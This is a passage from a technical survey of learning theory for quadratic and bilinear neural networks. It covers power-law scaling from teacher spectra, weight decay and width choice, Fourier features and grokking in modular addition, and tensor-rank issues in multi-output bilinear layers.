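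A short calculation extends the growth argument to bilinear units. With an output weight fixed at +1 and small starting weights, lₖ + rₖ grows along eigenvectors of S* with positive eigenvalues, and lₖ − rₖ grows along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, both at rates proportional to the eigenvalue's magnitude. The same bias should therefore favour eigenvectors with large eigenvalues of either sign, although the sample bounds above assume that S* has no negative eigenvalues.

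### From separate steps to a smooth curve

Large neural networks tend to improve smoothly, with a loss that follows a power law in training time, data or model size. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* shows that this smooth improvement is compatible with a network learning its directions one after another, even though such learning might be expected to make the loss fall in sudden drops.

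Its teacher has r perpendicular directions, where r grows more slowly than d, and direction j has strength j^(−γ). The student has m units with positive output weights. Its starting weights are not small, but in high dimensions they are almost perpendicular to every teacher direction, so the overlap with each direction again has to grow exponentially from a tiny value. The wait before the overlap with direction j becomes noticeable and the rise that follows both take time proportional to j^γ, the inverse of the direction's strength, but the wait is also multiplied by a factor of about log d. For large d, the rise is therefore short compared with the wait, and the student's alignment with each direction looks like a jump from 0 to 1.

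Now suppose the student has learned the first J directions. The remaining error is proportional to the sum of j^(−2γ) over all j > J. If γ > ½, replacing the sum with an integral gives J^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1). By time t the student has learned J = t^(1/γ) directions, or m if that is smaller, so the error scales as

t^(−(2γ−1)/γ) + m^(−(2γ−1)).

With γ = 1, for instance, the student learns direction j at time j. The first direction removes 61 percent of the error and the second 15 percent, so the early drops are easy to see. The remaining error falls from 5.8 percent at time 10 to 0.6 percent at time 100. In that interval the student learns 90 directions, each accounting for about half a percent of the original error or less. On logarithmic axes, the drops become smaller and closer together, and the curve approaches a straight line with slope −1.

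Each learning step is still abrupt, so the power law comes from the teacher's spectrum. If γ is below ½, the directions' strengths are so similar that the student has to learn a fixed fraction of all r directions before the error falls much. The student's width must then grow in proportion to r, and training takes about r times as long. If all directions are equally strong, the error falls in one sudden drop.

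These results describe gradient flow with unlimited data. The paper also analyzes stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. For γ > ½, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d² for kernel methods. For γ < ½ it is about dr^(1+γ), although the paper conjectures that dr would be enough for an optimal method. The theorem for γ > ½ keeps the student's width fixed as d grows, so it covers learning only the strongest directions. Unlike ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm also keeps the weight vectors perpendicular and of length 1 during training and fits their strengths afterwards. A simulation of ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 3,200 inputs and 2,400 teacher directions also showed a power law, which suggests that these restrictions are mainly for the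 proof.

The paper also tests other activations, always with a teacher that uses the same activation as the student. For an activation that adds a linear and a quadratic term, with 5,000 inputs and up to 512 student units, the measured slopes were −1.08 for γ = 1 and −1.38 for γ = 1.5, close to the −1 and −1.33 that the theory predicts for purely quadratic networks. ReLU networks had similar slopes after an initial drop, but the slope changed late in training, probably because of the higher-order terms in ReLU. However, the researchers chose by eye which part of each curve to fit. The experiments also used gradient descent on the average loss, so they do not test the effect of limited data.

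### Training repeatedly on the same examples

When training reuses the same examples many times, the weights come to depend on the errors in those examples, and the student can overfit. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies this case for gradient flow with weight decay λ. The teacher and student widths both grow in proportion to d, the number of examples grows as d², and all output weights are positive.

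Their general equations contain a memory term, because reusing the examples makes each update depend on all the earlier weights. To find out where training ends, Martin and colleagues assume that this memory fades and that the noise from the finite dataset becomes constant. With the hidden weights in the rows of W and S = WᵀW, up to scaling, the equation for late training is

dW/dt = 2cW(S* + δZ − S) − 2λW,

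where c is a constant that the theory determines. This is how a student would train with unlimited data if the teacher's matrix were S* + δZ instead of S*. The noise strength δ obeys the same equation as for the ideal learner and for weight decay. Training ends at the thresholded matrix from the theory of weight decay, cut to its m largest eigenvalues, with the threshold b = λ/c. For students with at least d units, this agrees with the theorem of Erba and colleagues, although the derivation is entirely different.

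The main prediction for narrower students is that they learn the same matrix as a student with d units, provided they have at least as many units as that matrix's rank. In the earlier example with 60 teacher units and 300 inputs, the solution just below the recovery threshold had a rank of about 131, so a student with 131 units should do as well as one with 300. Stronger weight decay lowers this minimum width, and label noise raises it. Below the minimum, the result depends on the number of units. A related calculation, which adds random noise to the training steps and then reduces it to zero, suggests that gradient flow still finds the best matrix of the permitted rank. With mixed output signs, however, the bad local minima of narrow networks could return.

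Width also affects the speed of convergence. The squared distance to the final matrix, divided by d, falls as t⁻³ above the minimum useful width but only as t⁻¹ below it. A rough argument gives both exponents. In a wide student, the slowest directions are those whose eigenvalues lie within about 1/t of the threshold b. They make up about 1/t of all directions, and each is still wrong by about 1/t, so the squared distance divided by d is about (1/t)(1/t)² = t⁻³. A narrow student can keep only m directions, and after time t it has not yet separated those whose eigenvalues lie within about 1/t of the cut-off. These also make up about 1/t of all directions, but keeping the wrong one causes an error that does not shrink with t, so the total falls only as t⁻¹.

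In simulations with 100 inputs, the test error often reached a minimum and then rose as the matrix approached its final value. This happened even with noiseless labels, but label noise made it worse and stronger weight decay reduced it. An analyst who compares checkpoints could therefore find that the matrix most closely resembles the teacher's before training ends.

Three steps of the derivation are not rigorous. Martin and colleagues replace the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian ones and assume that this does not change the course of training. They obtain the equations with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that mathematicians have justified in several simpler models. They also assume that the memory fades. Their stability check supports this assumption above the minimum useful width but is inconclusive below it, where some perturbations grow with the dimension. The simulations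 agree closely with the predicted errors and eigenvalue distributions in both cases, which is the best evidence for the results on narrow students.

### Choosing the width for the data

Adding units lets a student learn more of the teacher's directions but also lets it fit noise. Girardin and colleagues study how these effects combine for a teacher with eigenvalues proportional to i^(−γ), where γ > ½, and a fixed amount of label noise. The student has m units with positive output weights and is trained to the global minimum on n examples.

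The noise determines how many of the teacher's directions are visible in the data. Its largest eigenvalue is proportional to d/√n, while the i-th eigenvalue of the teacher is proportional to √d · i^(−γ). The teacher's eigenvalue is the larger one as long as i is below about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)). With weak weight decay and n between d and d², the test error then passes through four regimes as the student becomes wider:

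| Student width m | Test error scales as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| up to (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) | m^(−(2γ−1)) | the student misses visible directions |
| from there to n/d | md/n | additional units fit noise |
| above n/d | n/(md) | the noise spreads over more units, and its eigenvalues shrink |
| wider still | constant in m | the width limit no longer affects the error rate |

The first exponent is the same as in the theory of gradient flow with unlimited data. In the second regime, the error is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The number of weights equals the number of examples at m = n/d, and from about that point the student can fit the training labels perfectly.

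With γ = 1, d = 1,000 inputs and n = 100,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, the best width is 10 units, which gives an error about 0.1 times that of a constant prediction. At 100 units the relative error is about 1, so the student does no better than a constant prediction. As width increases further, the error falls and levels off at about 0.4 from roughly 250 units onwards. In such wide students, more data can increase the error as n approaches d², because the error peaks at the interpolation threshold. Once n exceeds d², the error at full width falls as d²/n.

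At the best width, the error scales as (n/d)^(−(1−1/(2γ))), which is the Bayes-optimal rate as long as n is below about d^(1+2γ). The exponent is half the one for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once, on noiseless labels. A wide student reaches the same rate as a student of the best width if one trains it with the right amount of weight decay, or if one trains it with weak weight decay and then keeps only the (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) largest eigenvalues of its matrix. Discarding small eigenvalues can therefore make the matrix more accurate as well as easier to read.

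The best weight decay sets the threshold b at about the noise level, which falls as 1/√n. If the loss is an average over examples, the penalty on S should therefore fall at the same rate. If weight decay is far too strong, or if n grows more slowly than d, all the weights become zero.

These scaling laws rest on the unproved formula for narrow students. Girardin and colleagues found that measured errors followed the predicted curves in simulations with up to 800 inputs, several values of γ and different amounts of label noise. The best width can jump as the noise changes, because two different widths give almost the same error. They showed this for γ = 0.6 but could not determine in general when it happens.

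### Whether the exponents apply to real models

All the experiments in these papers use Gaussian inputs and labels from an artificial teacher. None of the papers tests the exponents on a trained language model, and Girardin and colleagues do not expect the precise values to carry over directly to realistic deep networks. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* notes that its error formula resembles the empirical scaling laws of language models, which also add a power law in data to one in model size. This resemblance is weak evidence, because γ is a free parameter that can be chosen to match any measured exponent for width.

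A stricter test would check several exponents together. If the error falls with width m as m^(−w), then γ = (w + 1)/2, and the theory predicts an exponent of 2w/(w + 1) for training time and, with label noise and the best width, w/(w + 1) for data. For w = 1, these are 1 and ½. Measuring the spectrum of the learned matrices would give a separate estimate of γ. However, a real model's loss also includes a part that training can't remove, and misestimating that part would change all the fitted exponents.

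## Modular addition, a task where the learned solution can be derived

The solution to modular addition has a meaning that an analyst can understand. In most of the theory so far, the teacher's weights are random, so even a student that recovers them perfectly contains nothing to understand. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers x and y between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of x + y after division by p. For example, with p = 5, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2.

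The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the number's position and zeros elsewhere. It has 2p inputs and p outputs, and there are only p² possible examples, or 9,409 for p = 97. Each hidden unit has a weight u(x) for each first number x, v(y) for each second number y and w(c) for each possible answer c. It adds w(c)(u(x) + v(y))² to the score of c, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score.

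### How squares add angles

Fourier features are weights that follow a wave, such as u(x) = cos(2πkx/p + φ). The whole number k is the frequency and φ is the phase. Below, kx is short for the angle 2πkx/p. The product formula 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) turns the square of two waves into

(cos kx + cos ky)² = 1 + ½cos 2kx + ½cos 2ky + cos k(x + y) + cos k(x − y).

Only cos k(x + y) depends on the sum alone. The constant and the waves in 2x, 2y and x − y are unwanted.

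With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72 degrees. For x = 1 and y = 2, the cosines are 0.31 and −0.81, and the unit's value is the square of their sum, 0.25. If the unit's output weights are cos kc, the highest score goes to c = 0, although the right answer is 3. With these weights, 0 scores highest for every pair, because a square is never negative.

Units with shifted waves can cancel the unwanted terms. If a unit has phases φ for x, ψ for y and φ + ψ for the output, the useful term in its score is ½cos k(x + y − c), whatever the phases, while every unwanted term depends on φ and ψ. Six units with φ = 0°, 60°, …, 300° and ψ = 4φ cancel the unwanted terms exactly and leave 3cos k(x + y − c). In the example, the scores are 3 for the right answer, 0.93 for its two neighbours and −2.43 for the other two. Adding six units with frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 6 and brings all the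 others to −1.5.

One frequency is thus enough for correct answers, but the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 97, the best wrong answer would score only 0.2 percent below the right one. With all 48 frequencies, the waves add up at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

Bilinear units need less cancellation because a unit that multiplies a wave in x by a wave in y produces no terms in 2x or 2y. Three such units per frequency are enough.

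*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives an explicit solution for quadratic networks of any large width. The frequencies run through all possible values, the phases φ and ψ are random, and the output phase is again φ + ψ. The useful term grows in proportion to the width, while the unwanted terms grow only as its square root. Extra units therefore repeat the same features with different phases.

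Gromov then trained such networks with plain gradient descent on about half of all pairs. The learned weights were periodic, and their phases approximately followed the same rule. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula requires, because training adjusts the phases so that they cancel better than random phases.

### Why a large margin requires single frequencies

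Other weights can also get every answer right. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a quadratic network that fits the whole table without sparse frequencies. They use the margin to explain why training avoids such solutions. The margin is the smallest gap, across all input pairs, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score.

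Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues measure size with the L₂,₃ norm, which cubes the length of each unit's complete weight vector, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. A unit's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so replacing one strong unit with several weaker copies that add up to it leaves the norm unchanged. The cubic penalty that restores the nuclear norm in one-output networks works for the same reason.

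For a prime p > 2, a width of at least 4(p − 1) and training on all p² pairs, they prove that the largest possible margin at norm 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In every network that attains the maximum, each active unit has a single frequency, its three waves have equal amplitude, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Every such network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The 12-unit network above reaches this maximum, which is 0.030 for p = 5, even though the theorem assumes at least 16 units.

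The proof first averages the margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. If the phases match, a unit's contribution to this average is proportional to the sum, over frequencies, of the product of its three amplitudes. The norm constraint limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Dividing a unit's weight equally among q frequencies reduces each amplitude by a factor of √q and each product by a factor of q√q. Since there are q products, the total falls by a factor of √q, so a single frequency is best for each unit. The average is the same whichever frequency the unit uses. But the margin is set by the worst case, which equals the average only if all wrong answers have the same score, and that requires the network to use every frequency.

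An earlier theorem shows that if the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the norm, the margin at the global minimum approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty goes to zero. This doesn't prove that gradient descent finds the minimum, but in experiments with the L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the predicted value and almost all the power in each unit's input weights was at one frequency. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary weight decay because it penalizes squares instead of cubes, which favours fewer, stronger units.

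### The order in which frequencies appear

The margin theorem describes where training should end, but not how it gets there. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, approximate the path for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. In their approximation, units are either dormant, with almost no effect on the output, or active. Training alternates between two steps:

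1. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. The loss hardly changes until one unit has grown large enough to become active.
2. The active units adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant units.

To give the frequencies different strengths, Kunin and colleagues replace the one-hot vectors with shifted copies of a fixed vector, the template. The number x is encoded as the template shifted by x positions, and the correct output is the template shifted by x + y. They prove that a dormant quadratic unit aligns with the template's strongest frequency. Six or more aligned units can then learn that frequency completely, which removes it from the remaining error and leaves the next strongest to be learned. The network should therefore learn the frequencies in decreasing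 order of strength.

In a test with p = 20, 18 hidden units and a template containing frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, gradient descent learned the frequencies in that order, close to the predicted times. According to the theory, the three drops in loss remove 76, 19 and 5 percent of its initial value. The minimum waiting time scales with the inverse cube of a frequency's strength, so at the same starting size, a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long.

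The analysis uses all p² pairs and simplifies training by letting a whole group of units become active at once. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their approximation matches gradient flow covers only a much simpler kind of linear network.

The theory predicts no order for learning the frequencies in the original task, because all nonzero frequencies have the same strength in a one-hot vector. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) treats this case for bilinear units with complex weights. In that setting, the task consists of p equally strong Fourier components, and learning each one lowers the loss by 1/p of its initial value. Which frequency a unit learns must therefore depend on its starting weights.

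### Competition within a unit

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out this dependence in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Their theory mostly assumes squared units, while most of their experiments use ReLU. The two numbers being added share input weights, so the output phase should be twice the input phase.

For one frequency in one unit, let a be the amplitude in the input weights, b the amplitude in the output weights, and D twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all weights are small and training uses every pair, each frequency evolves independently:

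da/dt = 2p·ab·cos D, db/dt = p·a²·cos D, dD/dt = −p(4b + a²/b)·sin D.

The last equation as printed has a minus sign inside the brackets, which contradicts the conservation law the paper derives. The third equation drives D to zero, so the phases align. Once D is below 90 degrees, the first two equations make the amplitudes grow at a relative rate that increases with amplitude, so small initial differences become very large. For example, if two frequencies are already aligned and one starts with a 20 percent smaller amplitude, it grows less than fivefold by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold.

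He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that if all frequencies in a unit start with equal amplitudes, the one with the best initial alignment eventually dominates with high probability. The result depends on the starting conditions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one hidden unit does not always settle on a single frequency.

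The theory also predicts a side effect of sharing the input weights. Because φ and ψ are equal, some of the terms in 2x and 2y cannot cancel, even with perfectly distributed phases. They produce extra peaks at the answers 2x and 2y, but these are half as high as the peak at x + y, so the answer is still correct. For p = 23, x = 3 and y = 5, the main peak is at 8 and the extra ones are at 6 and 10.

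### Grokking

When researchers withhold part of the table for testing, they often observe grokking, in which the network fits its training data early but its test accuracy stays low and rises steeply only much later.

He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with weight decay on 75 percent of the pairs for p = 23. By the end of the memorization phase, test accuracy was about 70 percent, but only because shared input weights give (3, 5) and (5, 3) the same output. The network failed on pairs when neither order was in the training set. At this point, each unit already had a dominant frequency, mixed with weaker ones that fitted the training pairs. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the dominant one kept growing, and test loss fell sharply. Once the training loss was close to zero, weight decay alone slowly completed the process.

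Gromov observed grokking without any regularization, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Weight decay and adaptive optimizers did make grokking happen sooner and with less data.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the solution forms early. Swaroop trained ReLU networks on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 97, read off each unit's main frequency and phases, and replaced the weights with ideal waves. The rebuilt networks reached substantial test accuracy even when the originals had only just memorized the training data. When 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, the networks never generalized and ended at 0.4 percent accuracy. Rebuilding them raised accuracy to 95.8 percent, so a network can contain most of the right algorithm even when its outputs are almost always wrong.

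The training loss may not show such changes either. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proves that, for specially constructed starting weights, a network's features can change while its training loss stays almost constant.

When only part of the addition table is used for training, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues show in *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization* that quadratic networks with the largest margin, relative to their largest weight, generalize from about p^(5/3) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For p = 97, that would be roughly 2,000 of the 9,409 pairs. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a bound on test error from which this rate follows. With its printed constants, the bound exceeds 100 percent at p = 97, so it shows only how the number of examples needed grows with p.

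*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves a bound for any network that fits its training data. The bound requires about p examples per hidden unit, again up to logarithmic factors. At the widths in the margin theorem, that is more examples than the table contains, so the bound is useless there. But three hidden units with quadratic activation and shared input weights can solve the task for any odd p, so in principle a number of examples roughly proportional to p is enough. The bound does not imply that gradient descent would find such a narrow solution.

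### Other activations

He et al. replaced ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with x², x⁴ and |x|, but fell to about 4 percent (chance level for p = 23) with x or x³. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the linear part cancels across units with evenly spread phases, leaving an even function, like x².

The shape of the learned waves is less universal. Swaroop's ReLU networks learned input weights close to square waves, which jump between a positive and a negative value, although the phases still followed Gromov's rule almost perfectly. Networks that Swaroop constructed with random phases for p = 97 suggest a reason:

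| Hidden units | Squared units, cosine inputs | Squared units, square-wave inputs | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.6% | 80.2% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 98.6% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 98.5% |

All of these use cosine output weights. Cosine input weights are more accurate with squared units, while square-wave input weights are more accurate with ReLU. Squared units need far fewer neurons than ReLU with either type of input weight. A square wave consists of a main frequency and its odd multiples, and He et al. derive the same odd multiples, with decreasing strength, from the gradients of ReLU units.

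Squaring simplifies the theory, but He and colleagues report that quadratic networks often train unstably, because a few units with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. Normalizing the gradient reduces this instability. A sine activation would be a better choice for this task, since Huang and Li show that two sine units solve it exactly.

### What the match between theory and weights depends on

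Modular addition is the strongest case for joining learning theory to the study of mechanisms. The theorems derive specific weights from a training objective, and inspection of trained networks finds those weights unit by unit. However, Nanda and colleagues had already found Fourier features by taking apart small transformers before the theory was developed, as Morwani and colleagues recount. The value of the largest margin and the order of frequencies for a new template are therefore better tests of the theory, because it gave specific answers that experiments could have contradicted.

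All the derivations rely on a shift symmetry that the researchers knew in advance: adding 1 to x adds 1 to the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the statistics that drive early training are shift operations, for which waves are the natural coordinates. Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to some other groups, including the permutations of up to five objects. Without such structure, networks can fail to learn the task at all. Gromov's networks never exceeded 1 percent test accuracy on x³ + xy² + y modulo p, even when trained on 90 percent of the table. Nobody knows of a comparable symmetry for predicting text.

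The theorems about learned features also require one hidden layer and, mostly, the complete table. Some experiments go beyond these conditions. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) trained networks to add four numbers modulo 11 on half of all combinations and found weights similar to an extended version of Gromov's formula. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a model trained on compositional arithmetic and found a unit in its second-layer MLP that almost exactly matches the formula for frequency 11.

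An analyst who didn't know the symmetry could easily miss the waves. In the 12-unit network for p = 5, the interaction matrix of each output has four eigenvalues of 3.75, four of −3.75 and two of zero. The matrix is far from low-rank, and because its eigenvalues repeat, its eigenvectors are not unique and need not look like waves. The analyst can identify the frequencies only by comparing the matrices of different outputs.

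## A bilinear layer with many outputs

The MLPs of a bilinear transformer also require comparing outputs, but on a larger scale. Hundreds or thousands of outputs share one set of hidden units, and training adjusts D, L and R together.

### From a matrix to a tensor

Let pₖ be the k-th column of D, which holds the weights from hidden unit k to all C outputs. The unit adds pₖ(lₖ·x)(rₖ·x) to the output vector. In tensor form, its contribution is the outer product of pₖ, lₖ and rₖ, which is the array of all products of one entry from each vector. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. For a matrix, where each outer product has only two vectors, this is the usual rank.

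A layer with m hidden units therefore has a tensor of rank at most m. Only the symmetric part of each matrix affects the output, so the minimum number of bilinear units a function needs is the lowest rank of any tensor whose matrices have the required symmetric parts.

Squaring a complex number is a small example. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are the real and imaginary parts, the outputs are x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. Two bilinear units are enough, because the first output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and the second is already a product. The same function needs three squared units, for instance x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)². Two would fail because each square would have to be a linear combination of the two outputs. The matrix of a square has rank one, but a combination with coefficients α and β has the matrix with rows (α, β) and (β, −α), whose determinant is −(α² + β²), so it never has rank one. With one output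 and two inputs, two squared units always suffice.

### What is lost

In the same example, the first output's matrix has eigenvectors along the axes, and the second's has eigenvectors along the diagonals. The two matrices do not commute, so they have no common eigenbasis. Pearce and colleagues' method first picks an output direction. For the direction (cos θ, sin θ), the resulting matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1 whatever θ is, and its eigenvectors lie along the axes rotated by θ/2. Every direction in the input plane is therefore an eigenvector for some θ, and the eigenvectors for any one output direction do not describe the whole layer.

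Finding the smallest number of hidden units is also hard. *Rank regularization and Bayesian inference for tensor completion and extrapolation* (Bazerque, Mateos and Giannakis, 2013) notes that computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, whereas computing the rank of a matrix is routine. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) proves similar results for many other standard questions about third-order tensors. These results concern the worst case, and particular tensors can be easy. But an analyst generally has no efficient way to tell whether a layer with m hidden units could compute the same function with fewer.

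The third loss concerns approximation. For matrices, the Eckart–Young theorem gives the best approximation of any rank. For tensors, a best approximation may not exist, as de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, explain. Their main example translates into a layer with four inputs and the two outputs

x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₂.

Three bilinear units compute this exactly. Two cannot, because any combination that includes the first output has a matrix of rank four, while a bilinear unit has a matrix of rank at most two. But two units can come as close as we like. Take a large number N, and let the units and their output weights be

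- (x₁ + x₃/N)(x₂ + x₄/N), with output weights N and 1
- x₁x₂, with output weights −N and 0.

The large terms cancel, and the outputs are correct up to terms of size 1/N. With standard Gaussian inputs and N = 100, the squared error is about 0.01 percent of the outputs' variance. The error tends to zero as N grows, so the loss has no minimum, and the weights diverge as the fit improves. An analyst looking at either unit alone would see a large effect that the other unit almost cancels.

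According to de Silva and Lim, the third-order tensors without a best rank-two approximation fill a region of positive volume, provided every dimension is at least two, so such cases are not rare exceptions. Changing the measure of error does not remove the problem. Weight decay does, because the penalty grows without limit as the weights diverge, so a minimum exists.

### The width that landscape guarantees require

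For a network with d inputs, one output and trained output weights, d units with quadratic activation are enough to rule out spurious valleys. The general theorem of Venturi and colleagues covers any number of outputs but requires d(d+1)/2 units. With 512 inputs, that is 131,328 units instead of 512.

The larger number is the dimension of the space of quadratic functions. If a layer has that many units but their squares do not span the space, then one square is a combination of the others, and the other units' output weights can be adjusted to replace its contribution. That unit's input weights can then change without affecting the function until its square is independent of the others. Once the squares span the space, training D alone can reach any set of quadratic outputs, and the loss is convex in D. The same argument applies to bilinear units, because their products span the same space.

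A transformer MLP is far narrower. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, each bilinear unit has 1,536 weights. Two degrees of freedom per unit only rescale its vectors, so the layer has about 3.1 million effective parameters. The 512 interaction matrices together have about 67 million free entries, so the layer can represent only a low-dimensional subset of the quadratic functions.

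That subset is not convex, so for some convex loss the training landscape has bad minima and spurious valleys. The argument is the one Arjevani and colleagues use for narrow networks with one output. Every quadratic function is an average of functions that single units can compute, so a convex set containing all the single-unit functions would contain every quadratic function. By the parameter count, the result applies to every layer of this shape with fewer than about 43,800 hidden units. It doesn't show that the losses and data used in practice cause such problems.

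### What weight decay penalizes

Doubling lₖ and halving pₖ leaves the function unchanged but changes the weight-decay penalty. To find the cheapest scaling, define the strength of a unit as c = ‖p‖‖l‖‖r‖, the product of the lengths of its three vectors. The average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product, so

‖p‖² + ‖l‖² + ‖r‖² ≥ 3(‖p‖²‖l‖²‖r‖²)^(1/3) = 3c^(2/3).

The two sides are equal when all three vectors have length c^(1/3). Training with weight decay λ on D, L and R therefore minimizes the loss plus 3λ Σₖ cₖ^(2/3). Bazerque and colleagues published this result for filling in missing entries of tensors such as brain scans, but their printed equation omits the factor of 3.

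The three lengths are equal at every critical point, not only at the global minimum. Stretching any one of the three vectors by the same small factor changes the function in the same way, so at a critical point it must also change the penalty by the same amount. An analyst can check whether trained weights satisfy this equality, but it need not hold exactly with optimizers such as AdamW, which apply weight decay as a separate shrinking step.

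The penalty favours a few strong units over many weak ones. It is 6 for two units of strength 1, and 4.76 for one unit of strength 2. It also favours sharing units between outputs. If two outputs both contain the product x₁x₂ with coefficient 1, the penalty is 6 with two separate units, but 3.78 with a single unit with p = (1, 1), which has strength √2. Penalizing the nuclear norm of each output's matrix separately would not favour sharing.

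The drawback is that the penalty is not convex. The penalty at strength 1 is 3, which is higher than 2.38, the average of the penalties at strengths 0 and 2. Suppose a component has strength t in the target, and its learned strength s minimizes ½(s − t)² + 3λs^(2/3). With λ = 0.25, a component of strength 3 shrinks to 2.64 and one of strength 1 disappears. The nuclear norm with a threshold of 0.5, which has the same slope at s = 1, would give 2.5 and 0.5. Under the 2/3-power penalty, the best strength is zero until t reaches about 1.19 and then jumps to 0.59. The learned strengths can therefore have a clear gap even when the target strengths do not.

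Similar penalties arise whenever a model multiplies several trained matrices. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, prove that penalizing the squared entries of three matrix factors amounts to penalizing the 2/3 powers of the singular values of their product. For L factors the power is 2/L, so with two factors the power is 1 and the penalty is the nuclear norm. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) uses this rule to study slow changes late in training. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) explains that lower powers approximate the rank more closely, but that the penalty is not convex when the power is below 1.

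### The same penalty with one output

This effect can occur with a single output. In a quadratic network with one output, weight decay on both layers imposes the 2/3-power penalty described earlier, which is about 1.89 s^(2/3) for an eigenvalue of size s.

The corresponding penalty for a one-output bilinear layer follows from a short calculation. The matrix of a bilinear unit with output weight 1 has the eigenvalues ½(l·r + ‖l‖‖r‖) and ½(l·r − ‖l‖‖r‖). One is never negative, the other is never positive, and their absolute values add up to ‖l‖‖r‖, the strength of the unit. A single unit can therefore supply a positive and a negative eigenvalue for the price of their sum. The lowest possible penalties for three matrices with the same nuclear norm are:

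| Eigenvalues of S | Nuclear norm | Squared units | Bilinear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3.78 | 6.00 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.76 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 3.78 | 4.76 |

With both kinds of unit, weight decay favours eigenvalues (2, 0) over (1, 1), but only with bilinear units does it favour (1, −1) over (1, 1). It therefore pushes bilinear layers towards pairs of eigenvalues with opposite signs. Such pairs in a trained layer may come from weight decay rather than from the data.

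With one output, cubing the weight norms in the penalty gives the nuclear norm again, and the problem is again convex and solvable. Bazerque and colleagues point out that with many outputs, cubing also turns the penalty into Σₖ cₖ. Minimizing this sum over all the ways of building a given tensor gives a convex norm, but one that is generally intractable to compute. Bartan and Pilanci's multi-output program instead penalizes the absolute value of each output weight. This keeps the problem tractable, but the penalty no longer favors sharing units between outputs.

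### Why one output leaves the hidden units ambiguous

Many outputs also bring an advantage, which is that they can fix the role of individual hidden units. With one output and squared units, the function never does this if the network has more than one unit. Let u and v be two weighted sums of the inputs. Then

u² + v² = ½(u + v)² + ½(u − v)²,

and any other rotation of u and v works as well. Units with opposite signs mix in a similar way, for example

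u² − v² = ((5u + 3v)/4)² − ((3u + 5v)/4)².

In general, S = WᵀJW, where J is a diagonal matrix of output signs. Arjevani and colleagues observe that replacing W with MW leaves S unchanged for any matrix M with MᵀJM = J. These matrices form a continuous group, which produces the family of equivalent weight settings mentioned earlier.

Weight decay on both layers can break this tie, because the sum of 2/3 powers is smaller when the same total strength is split unequally. Suppose S has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Two units along the eigenvectors have a penalty of 5.82, while two units of strength 2 that give the same S have a penalty of 6.00. At the global minimum, the hidden units of a quadratic network therefore align with the eigenvectors if the eigenvalues are distinct. But this alignment is due to the penalty rather than the function, and the difference in penalty is small.

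### Two outputs that share two units

Now let u = x₁ and v = x₁ + x₂, and give a network two outputs, u² + v² and u² + 2v². Rotating u and v still preserves the first output but changes the second. To see that no other pair of squared units computes both, take any combination of the outputs with coefficients α and β. It equals

(α + β)u² + (α + 2β)v²,

which is a multiple of a single square only if one of the two brackets is zero. The only squares available are thus multiples of u² and v². Two units that compute both outputs must have squares of this kind, so their weights are unique up to order and scale.

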